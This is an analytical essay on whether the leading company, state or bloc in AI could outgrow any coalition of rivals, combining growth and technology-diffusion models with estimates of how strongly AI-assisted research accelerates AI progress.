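# Increasing Returns to AI Capability: Could a Leader Outgrow Any Coalition Before It Forms?

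## The claim that an AI leader could outgrow any coalition

A common argument in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and power is based on increasing returns. On this view, the company or state with the most capable AI can use it to improve AI and spend the proceeds on further improvement, so its lead grows when one would expect it to fade. Rivals who could restrain it together today might be unable to do so in a few years. Economists and AI researchers have modelled parts of this process, and they disagree about most of its steps.

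Suppose the *leader*, the actor with the most capable AI, has 10 units of productive capacity, counting everything its people, machines and AI systems can do in a year. Three *followers*, the actors behind it, have 6 units each. Together they have 18, so if they act as one they can outbuild the leader or make it accept conditions. If the leader's capacity then grows tenfold over two years and each follower's grows fivefold, the leader ends with 100 units and the followers with 90 between them. Each follower is far stronger than before, but their coalition is no longer large enough. If capacities grow at constant percentage rates, the leader overtakes the coalition after about twenty months.

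*Balancing* means combining strength to restrain an actor that threatens to dominate the rest. The twenty months are a *closing window*, the period in which a feasible coalition could still match the leader. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the leader grows faster than each follower, and most of the dispute is about whether anything in AI development would make that true.

### Terms

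A lead can be measured as a ratio or as a length of time. The *ratio lead* is how many times more capable or productive the leader is than a follower at the same moment. In the case above, it rises from about 1.7 to 3.3. The *time lead* is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. At the followers' own pace, it rises from about eight months to eighteen. The two measures rise together here, but they don't always.

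*Increasing returns* means that the more there is of something, the faster it grows in percentage terms. Ordinary economic growth lacks this property. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the American and British economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British and both grow at the same percentage rate, it stays eight times the size. Under increasing returns, the larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate, so the ratio between them rises.

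Economists state the condition with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they write as A: the less computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level, the higher A is. The yearly flow of improvements is Ȧ. The quantity that matters is the total elasticity of the flow with respect to the stock,

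E = d log Ȧ / d log A,

with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. If E is below 1, each gain makes the next one proportionally smaller and growth slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate itself rises as A rises, and Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. A *feedback loop*, a process whose output becomes an input to its own next round, is a much weaker thing. As they point out, most technologies have one.

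Increasing returns can also exist without self-sustaining acceleration. A leader's research might keep speeding up because its revenue buys enough new computing power each year, but would slow down if its computing power stayed constant. Its growth would then depend on chips, electricity and customers, which other actors may control.

*Compute* is the hardware capacity used to train, test and run AI models. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the actor that first had it to others. It happens through published research, departing staff, espionage, products that buyers can study, and *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Diffusion is most complete with an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the model after releasing it.

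The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several of the same tests to work out the tests' relative difficulty, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. The index ranks models well, but it does not directly give a ratio lead. Converting a gap in points into a ratio requires working out how much more research or output the extra points yield.

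The argument ends in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a *decisive strategic advantage*, in which a leader's technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A leader could have this ability and never use it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), defines a milder economic counterpart, in which the leader's early advantage compounds until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in a useful time. A leader might reach that position while still far from able to dominate the world.

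### The four premises

The argument that a leader could outgrow any coalition has four premises:

1. Capability feeds its own growth.
2. The leader keeps most of the gain to itself.
3. The resulting lead becomes large enough to defeat any feasible coalition.
4. This happens faster than a coalition can form and act.

If capability does not feed its own growth, there is no reason to expect the leader to grow faster than its followers. Ratios stay roughly where they are, and three followers with a combined 18 units against the leader's 10 keep their majority. The premise that capability feeds its own growth has not yet been proven. The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's feedback below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is strengthening. In a research note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out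 a long and rapid acceleration. They see several possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Even a very strong feedback loop does little for the leader if others can use the resulting models. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill, a co-author of the same paper, gives an example in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps train GPT-7, which helps train GPT-8. A follower then uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The follower is now ahead and has spent far less on research, since it never paid for the two models in between. Whitfill supposes that people expect OpenAI to bar GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asks whether anyone has argued why it would be able to, legally or technically. The example assumes that the follower gets useful access to GPT-8. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would avoid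 the problem but lose the revenue from selling that model.

The leader may keep its gains and grow faster than each rival, and still be weaker than all of them together. Forethought gives an example involving trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone gained access to growth-accelerating AI at once and the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would behave as one economy with three quarters of world output, and under increasing returns they would outgrow the United States. Outgrowing any feasible coalition is therefore much harder than outgrowing the runner-up. The limit to feasible coalitions matters too, because nobody expects every other country to join one.

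The last condition is that the leader must outgrow its rivals before they can form a coalition. A leader on course to surpass the rest of the world in thirty years gives its rivals thirty years to respond. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small than by acting after it has widened. His model has only one follower, however, so it does not show how long three followers would need to agree.

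The argument needs all four premises to be true. If a reader gave each a probability of 70 per cent, conditional on the premises before it, the probability that all four hold would be about 24 per cent. The premises also affect one another. Secrecy that protects the leader's gains may reduce the sales that finance its growth, and a lead that grows quickly may alarm the followers into acting sooner. Even if the argument fails, dominance may be possible by another route. Forethought describes one in which a country uses a temporary lead to seize unclaimed resources, above all solar energy in space, and so makes the lead permanent.

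### The case that followers stay close

Christiano (2018) takes the opposing view in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Before any project has an overwhelmingly capable AI system, several will therefore have slightly less capable ones, which would already transform the economy and confer almost as much military strength. The most advanced system would then enter a world already full of strong AI, with only a modest edge over the next best. Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the present doubling time of about 25 years, and points to British economic output, which rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution.

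Continuous progress alone would leave a leader slightly ahead at every moment, and diffusion then erodes that small lead. During the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that others had paid to invent. In AI, Forethought cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. I think the strongest point is that much of this diffusion is voluntary. A leader earns money from AI by selling its use, and customers abroad gain machines and know-how by using it.

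Together, these points make up the view that Kokotajlo (2019) describes and disputes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. On this view, no single project will produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, other projects will always be only slightly less powerful, and coalitions will offset the frontrunner's advantage. History largely supports this view. The great powers of the industrial age kept one another in check, and none took over the world.

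Kokotajlo grants that AI progress will be continuous, but he put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. He argues that a leader need not out-innovate everyone else, because it can combine all public discoveries with its own private ones, while its rivals have only the public discoveries and fewer private ones of their own. He also supposes that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, so that a lead of months could matter as much as a lead of decades once did. He later withdrew a central step of the argument because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. The correction does not affect his point that a close follower is not necessarily nearly equal, since a follower six months behind may be far weaker if six months bring a great deal of progress.

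### Companies, states and blocs

The leader may be a company, a state or a bloc of states, and the argument's premises do not hold equally well for each. In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI make the most capable models, followed by other American developers and the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

A company is best placed to keep its gains because it has one management and a limited staff, and it can refuse sales that would help a rival. Kokotajlo notes that whole economies leak far more than single AI projects. But a company is also small. Forethought considers it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. Its government can also tax it, break it up or take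 it over without waiting for allies. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but Christiano did not say the same of companies. Kokotajlo replies that small entities often gain control of large ones, and he imagines a company that captures its government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

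A state already has an army, a tax base and territory, so the premise about defeating a coalition is easier for it to meet. Keeping the gains is harder, because American AI companies compete for foreign customers and the government would have to block many profitable sales to stop the technology from spreading. Forethought judges that this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which a small group that had seized power might manage, and that it would offend many people who value free trade and alliances with other democracies. The coalition against a state would consist of other states, with no higher authority to make them cooperate.

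A bloc has the best starting position. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, a majority that a single country would first have to win, and their export controls on AI chips are an early attempt to limit diffusion. But a bloc has more members through whom technology can leak, and those members have reason to distrust the project. Forethought gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners. People who foresee this may refuse to join. A shared ideology or credible commitments might reassure them, and Forethought finds the case for shared ideology persuasive. If the bloc held together, the coalition would itself be the leader, and only the actors it had shut out would be left to balance against it.

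## How a lead grows in size while staying fixed in time

A lead can stay the same length in years while growing in size each year. Whether it does depends on the growth law, the rule that links an actor's growth rate to its present level. In the example of the leader with 10 units and its three followers with 6, the growth rates were unequal by assumption. A stricter test gives every actor the same growth law and constants, so they differ only in where they start.

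### Growth from an actor's own level

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is the same at every level. Suppose a leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.8, and both grow at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. After ten years the leader is at 2.72 and the follower at 2.17, so the absolute gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.54. The leader is still 1.25 times the follower's size, and the follower still needs about 2.2 years to reach the leader's current level. Three such followers together have 2.4 times the leader's capacity at the start and at every later date, so with equal exponential growth they can outweigh the leader however late they form a coalition.

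Under hyperbolic growth the rate is proportional to the level, so an actor twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses this proportionality as the property that identifies hyperbolic growth. An actor that starts at Y0 follows the path

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where k is the growth rate of an actor whose level is 1. Forethought drew its curves of national output with the same equation. As an illustration, let k be 0.1 a year, with the leader again at 1 and three followers at 0.8 each. The leader begins by growing at 10 per cent a year and each follower at 8 per cent.

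| Year | Leader | Each follower | Ratio lead | Three followers together | Time lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.40 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.5 |
| 8.75 | 8.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 2.86 | 3.50 | 8.57 | 2.5 |

The time lead stays constant because a follower's growth depends only on its own level. Each follower passes through every level exactly as the leader did, two and a half years later. At year 9 each follower stands at 2.86, where the leader stood at year 6.5. The ratio lead is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last two and a half years. That factor rises from 1.25 at the start to 3.5 at year 9, and the leader overtakes the three followers combined at year 8.75.

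The same reasoning applies to any law in which an actor's growth depends only on its own level. Hyperbolic growth is the case in which E, the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use, equals 2. If E is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the time lead is still constant, at 2.1 years, but the ratio lead falls from 1.25 to 1.11 over twenty years. A constant time lead produces a growing ratio lead only if E exceeds 1.

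How far above 1 matters a great deal. With E at 2 the window closes after 8.75 years, with E at 1.5 it closes after almost seventeen, and with E at 1.1 it takes about eighty, although the leader starts out growing at 10 per cent a year in all these cases. The size of the head start has a smaller effect. Under hyperbolic growth, n equal followers that each start at a fraction s of the leader's level lose their combined superiority after

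T = (n − 1/s) / (k(n − 1)) years.

Three followers that start at 95 per cent of the leader's level have 9.7 years to form a coalition, and three that start at half its level have five. So even followers close to the leader today can have little time if growth is strongly hyperbolic, while followers far behind can have a long time if E is barely above 1.

Followers would also have trouble seeing the closing date approach. Halfway to it, the three followers in the table still have more than twice the leader's capacity, and one year before it they have 1.4 times as much. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* notes that hyperbolic curves in general change from slow to fast growth over their whole length, so nobody can assign the change to a date. A coalition therefore could not use a visible take-off as its signal to form, because the curve has none.

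In the example, the formula makes the leader's level infinite at year 10, so real growth must depart from it before then. Forethought expects that a country which had outgrown the others would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that the others would then catch up. We can calculate how soon from the constant time lead. Suppose growth stops at a level of 10, which the leader reaches at year 9. The three followers' combined level matches the leader's again at year 9.5, after the leader has outweighed them for nine months, and each follower reaches 10 on its own at year 11.5. With a ceiling of 100, the leader outweighs the coalition for almost three and a half years, and however high the ceiling, the period stays below three years and nine months. The leader would have to use its superiority for something lasting while it had it, such as taking the unclaimed resources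 that Forethought discusses.

### What it means to add followers together

The last two calculations assume that capabilities add up. This is reasonable for factories, electricity and chips, since three countries with 0.8 units each have 2.4 units together, but much less reasonable for the quality of an AI system. Three laboratories whose models are all worse than the leader's do not get a better model than the leader's just by forming a coalition, and much of their knowledge overlaps.

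If overlap makes the three followers worth only two separate ones, the closing date moves from year 8.75 to year 7.5. If they are worth one and a half, it moves to year 5, and if they are worth 1.25 or less, the leader outweighs them from the first day. Any estimate of a closing window therefore depends on assumptions about which capabilities matter in a contest and how well those capabilities combine.

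Followers can also fully merge their research and production instead of only adding their strength together. If growth depends on size, they then become one actor of size 2.4, which grows at 24 per cent a year while the leader grows at 10. Forethought's argument that trading blocs, not single countries, outgrow one another rests on this mechanism. The date of 8.75 years is then also the last point at which a merger works. Followers that merge in year 8 have 6.7 units against the leader's 5 and grow faster than it from then on. Followers that merge in year 9 have 8.6 against 10 and fall further behind.

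An alliance whose members promise to resist together but do their research separately gets no such benefit. It is stronger than the leader until year 8.75, then loses that advantage unless its members have already used it to change the leader's course.

### Followers that copy

The analysis so far assumes that followers learn nothing from the leader. Economists have studied what happens when followers do learn since 1966, when Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* set out two models of how new techniques reach their users. Their example was American agriculture, where better-educated farmers adopted new methods earlier. The models distinguish the level of technology in practice from the theoretical level, which everyone would use if knowledge spread instantly. The theoretical level grows exponentially at a rate λ.

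In Nelson and Phelps's first model, the technology in use is the best that was known a fixed number of years earlier, and education shortens this lag. The same lead in time becomes a larger ratio lead when technology advances faster. If technology advances at a rate λ of 2 per cent a year, a user with a lag of two and a half years is 5 per cent behind the frontier. If λ is 30 per cent, the frontier is more than twice the user's level. Nelson and Phelps thought the model's assumption of a fixed lag was unreasonable, because it meant people would wait as long to adopt a very profitable technique as a barely profitable one.

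Their second model makes the speed of adoption depend on the gap between practice and the frontier. Each year practice closes a fraction c of that gap. When the gap is wide, practice therefore grows fast, and the proportional gap narrows until practice is growing at λ, the same rate as the frontier. After that, the ratio of the frontier to practice stays constant. The gap closes completely only if the frontier stops moving, and the faster the frontier moves, the wider the proportional gap that remains.

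Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, turned this into a model of leading and following countries by giving each country some growth of its own. If the leader grows at gL, and the follower grows at gF from its own efforts and also closes a fraction c of the gap each year, then the follower's share of the leader's level, s, changes at the rate

ds/dt = c − s(c + gL − gF).

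The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

s = c / (c + gL − gF).

A follower whose own research is slower therefore ends up at a constant share of the leader's level and grows at the leader's rate. Three equal followers can together match the leader indefinitely if that share is at least one third, which requires c to be at least half the difference between gL and gF. In the opening example, where the leader grew tenfold in two years and its followers fivefold, closing a little over 17 per cent of the gap each year would have been enough to keep the window open.

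Benhabib and Spiegel also considered a version in which copying gets harder with distance, because a follower far from the frontier may lack the skills or equipment to use what it sees there. They multiply the copying term by the follower's share of the leader's level, so the two versions nearly agree when the follower is close behind and diverge as it drops back. They call the first version *confined exponential* diffusion and the second *logistic*. In the logistic version, catch-up is fastest at middle distances, and the share settles at (c + gF − gL)/c if that is positive. Otherwise the share goes to zero, and the follower falls behind for good.

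The table below shows how much depends on the choice. In it, the leader grows at 50 per cent a year, three followers start at 0.8 and grow at 20 per cent a year from their own research, and all rates compound continuously.

| Fraction of the gap copied each year | Window if copying is equally easy at any distance | Window if copying gets harder with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closes after 2.9 years | closes after 2.9 years |
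| 10 per cent | closes after 4.7 years | closes after 3.5 years |
| 30 per cent | never closes (each follower settles at 50 per cent) | closes after 5.8 years |
| 60 per cent | never closes (each settles at 67 per cent) | never closes (each settles at 50 per cent) |

With three followers, the logistic version needs a copying rate of 45 per cent a year to keep the window open, rather than 15 per cent.

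In a 2005 chapter of the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The data favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States, and found 27 countries below that level. Over the next 35 years, 22 of them fell further behind. This is limited evidence for the threshold, because they estimated it from the same 35 years, and they do not call the comparison a formal test. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

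For AI, the equivalent of schooling would be whatever a follower needs before it can use a leader's discoveries, such as chips, experienced engineers and a strong model of its own. The countries that fell behind for good had very little schooling. A rival that already trains models close to the frontier resembles the countries that caught up, at least until it loses access to chips or the leader adopts methods the rival cannot run.

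Benhabib and Spiegel also ask why anyone who must pay to innovate would not wait to get the technology free. In the simplest version of their model, a follower does best to put all its skilled people into copying while it is far behind and all of them into original research once it is close. Whitfill's hypothetical follower, which builds GPT-9 with help from GPT-8, is the extreme case of copying. Benhabib and Spiegel conclude that imitation must cost something, or innovation must bring some private advantage, for anyone to stay in front.

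### When the frontier speeds up

Nelson and Phelps held the frontier's growth rate constant, but the argument about AI is that the rate will rise. Their second model gives a first idea of what a rising rate would do if followers did no research of their own and copied 30 per cent of the gap to the frontier each year.

| Frontier's growth rate | Follower's share of the frontier | Time lead | Three followers together |
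|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 94 per cent | 3.2 years | 2.8 times the leader |
| 30 per cent a year | 50 per cent | 2.3 years | 1.5 times the leader |
| 100 per cent a year | 23 per cent | 1.5 years | 0.7 times the leader |

The followers' combined strength has gone from almost three times the leader's to less than the leader's, even though the time lead has halved. An observer who measures the lead only in months would miss this and could easily conclude that the followers are catching up.

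Suppose the leader and the three followers grow hyperbolically as in the first table, with k at 0.1 and starting levels of 1 and 0.8, and each follower also copies 30 per cent of the gap every year. The followers reach about 93 per cent of the leader's level, but their share later falls because the leader's growth rate rises without limit while the copying rate stays fixed. The window closes shortly before year 10, only fourteen months later than without copying. By then the leader is at about 240 times its starting level, compared with 8 times without copying. If the acceleration hit physical or economic limits at 100, the window would never close. Under hyperbolic growth, a fixed copying rate is never enough in principle, but it greatly raises the level the leader must reach to outgrow the coalition.

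The outcome changes again if copying speeds up in proportion to research. If followers always copy at half the leader's current growth rate, each settles at half the leader's level, and three of them together outweigh it however fast it grows. For three followers to outweigh the leader, their copying rate has to stay above one third of its growth rate. A leader growing at 10 per cent a year is therefore outweighed if followers copy more than 3.3 per cent of the gap each year. For a leader growing at 100 per cent a year, the threshold is a third of the gap.

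*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower of this kind to study agreements that restrain AI development. The follower starts six months behind at full speed. It advances through its own research, with the same research productivity as the leader, and through diffusion, which ends if it overtakes the leader. The model separates two quantities that people often treat as one. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The *catch-up time* is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead.

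A follower that relies on copying can take much longer to catch a leader that has stopped than its calendar lag suggests, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the earlier leader grows at 50 per cent a year, while a follower grows at 20 per cent on its own and copies 30 per cent of the gap each year. The follower settles at half the leader's level, which the leader reached 1.4 years earlier. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 2.2 years to draw level. Under the hyperbolic law without copying, the calendar lag and the catch-up time are both 2.5 years. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than its calendar lag suggests if its rivals mostly copy, and for exactly as long as the lag if they do all their research themselves.

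Diffusion can sometimes help acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI developers as a network. Each developer has a reproduction number for improvements that lead to further improvements in-house, and some of its improvements also feed the other developers. As with an epidemic, a process sustains itself if its reproduction number is above 1. The paper derives a threshold for the whole network from all these links. Suppose two developers each have an internal number of 0.8, too low to sustain acceleration alone, and each passes on improvements to the other with a strength of 0.3. Their combined number is 1.1, so sharing starts an acceleration that neither would have had alone. It also keeps the two level, because the links are equally strong in both directions. A lead has the most room to grow in the paper's closed-laboratory scenario, where the loops are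 strong inside each organisation and the exchange between them is weak.

### Hoarded ideas and the correction of 2019's argument

Kokotajlo described the same problem in terms of ideas. In his 2019 model, several projects research technology, and each decides whether to publish a discovery or keep it private. Every project can use the published discoveries, so the one with the largest private hoard leads. If it makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, the gap between their hoards widens every year.

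He had to explain why the hoard would stay private while research ran ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that leaks and spying would become only a little more common, since the same kinds of people would work in the same kinds of companies and governments and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also argued that the pressure to sell would not grow a hundredfold. The AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, and he thought a leading project could live on investors' or government money for around five years and might build a lead of up to three years in that time.

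*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* divides the argument into three claims. The first is that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be decisive in a fast transition, the second is that leads of that length are common today, and the third is that there is a reasonable chance one of them would last for a few years. The review still supports the first two claims. The mistake in the original defence of the third was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time.

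Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If everybody innovates ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

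He explains this with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a motorway ramp. If the second enters three seconds after the first, it stays three seconds behind for the whole ramp, but the distance between them grows from 30 metres at 10 metres a second to 90 metres at 30 metres a second. The cars correspond to the case in which every project hoards all its ideas. In his model, a project's progress is proportional to the ideas it can use, so its stock of ideas grows exponentially. The time lead and the ratio between the two projects' stocks stay constant, while the absolute difference between the stocks grows. The leader's proportional lead increases only if growth is faster than exponential, as in the hyperbolic example.

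In the more realistic case, a leading project makes 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes 90 per cent from discoveries open to everyone. This is like a strong wind supplying nine tenths of the first car's acceleration and pushing the second car equally hard. The distance between the cars grows only slightly while both go much faster, so the gap in seconds shrinks. If the cars stayed 30 metres apart while speeding up from 10 to 30 metres a second, the gap would shrink from three seconds to one.

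The share of ideas made in-house also limits the ratio. Over a long period, a leader that makes 10 per cent of its new ideas itself ends up with about 1.1 times as many ideas as a follower that has only the public ones. At 30 per cent it has about 1.4 times as many. Kokotajlo thought that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation, and a factor of 1.4 does not look decisive, so the claim seems to need a further feedback in which more ideas make research much faster.

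Readers who replied to the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* disagreed about how much the correction changes. One thought it adjusted the time margins but left the core claim intact. Kokotajlo agreed that the claim in his title survived, but he thought the argument for it had turned into "something close to the opposite conclusion", since a force that automatically shortens leads makes a decisive advantage less likely the more widely progress is spread. Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, in which case the shrinking time lead would be harmless. Kokotajlo answered that it might. His own model assumed that the time lead needed for dominance falls as progress speeds up, and he said a better model would probably work with ideas directly.

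His assumption and his correction largely cancel each other out. If research runs ten times as fast, a hoard of fixed size gives the leader a tenth of the time, but dominance also takes only a tenth of the time. The speed-up therefore doesn't change whether a leader can dominate. It helps the leader only if the leader's hoard grows faster than the public stock of ideas.

A third reader doubted that ideas in different fields come at the same pace. If the easy discoveries in each field come first and then run out, progress would come in jumps, and one project could suddenly be far ahead in one capability and behind in others. An overwhelming advantage in a single important capability would then be easier to get than a broad one. Kokotajlo accepted part of this, but suspected that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, the jumps might average out into smooth and fairly even progress.

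A reader's argument about leaks did the most to restore Kokotajlo's original position. Spying and the movement of staff depend on people and institutions, which the reader suggested may not speed up nearly as much as AI research does. Hoarding would then become easier as research got faster. In the copying models, this corresponds to a low copying rate and a rapidly growing frontier, which cause followers' share of the leader's level to fall. Kokotajlo said he had had something like this in mind from the beginning and still expected it to play a part, but did not know whether it would be strong enough to outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. Some channels could well speed up along with research, since AI systems that do research quickly can also study a rival's published results or stolen code quickly. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely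 this time than it was in the past.

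## AI systems that speed up AI research

The closing dates for hyperbolic growth assume that an actor's growth rate rises with its own level. The usual reason to expect this in AI is that AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Some estimates of how much growth this adds imply a feedback loop that fades, and others imply one that keeps accelerating.

### How the loop works

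A laboratory makes better models partly by finding better algorithms, meaning network designs, training methods and ways of using data that achieve the same capability with less computing power. Researchers find them by forming ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A more capable model can do some of this work, so the laboratory does more research even if it hires nobody, and it finds improvements sooner. Better algorithms let it train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model then helps with the research.

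A model that writes code ten times as fast speeds up research very little if researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. Improvements also get harder to find, because a laboratory can make each one only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that have already been made, removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

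Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three elasticities, with staff and computing power held fixed:

- the return to research, which is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that one per cent more research effort eventually brings, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding improvements
- the response of research effort to the capability of the models that assist it
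- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

If the product is above 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating on its own. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms gives a better model and more research, which lead to a further improvement of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and the total approaches 20 per cent. If it is 1.2, the same improvement leads to a further 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent, and each gain is larger than the last.

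A loop below the threshold can still widen a lead. With a product of 0.5, a laboratory gets twice the long-run benefit from added staff or chips that it would get without the loop, and with a product of 0.8 it gets five times as much. A laboratory that adds staff or chips faster than its rivals therefore pulls ahead by more than those additions alone would produce.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the compute available for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, the gain associated with doubling its training compute.

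They have almost no evidence on how much a better model increases research effort, so they calculate what increase would make the product 1. The answer is about 15 per cent for each additional ECI point. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort. This in time doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds another 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

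For comparison, they estimate the gain per point since the appearance of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Anthropic released its own, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which puts the product a little under 0.6. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

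The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The Anthropic survey was also published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. Research output also rises less than engineers' output, because research uses chips and other inputs that don't increase when engineers work faster.

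A cross-check using a formula suggested by Cunningham and colleagues also points to a weak feedback loop. In the formula, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Older estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the response would reach 15 per cent only if running AI systems took up about half of all research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. This evidence is also weak, because the estimates are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks.

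Estimates of the return to research are no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and switching from one to another changes the threshold greatly when the rest of the calibration stays the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 42 per cent |
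| 2.5 times | Initial training at the largest scale | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | Initial training (the estimate they use) | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | The whole development process, a newer estimate | 7 per cent |

If the tenfold figure is right, even 9 per cent is above the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it yields less progress than assumed and the threshold is higher.

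Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. I don't think we can tell from an average over 16 points whether it has already risen. If researchers had become twice as productive over the first 12 points and twice as productive again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four would have raised productivity by about 19 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold.

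### What laboratories report about themselves

Published figures on research automation measure different things. Anthropic (September 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise this work. This figure appears to rest on a catalogue that Tadepalli describes. In it, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided Anthropic's model development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the ratings for each category.

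Even an accurate figure for the share of research work that AI does would not show how much faster research goes. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks are complements, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the gain from automating the others. If AI fully took over 26 per cent of the work, research output could rise by a factor of at most 2.2, even with unlimited computing power. The real gain would be smaller, because compute is limited and people still supervise the AI systems.

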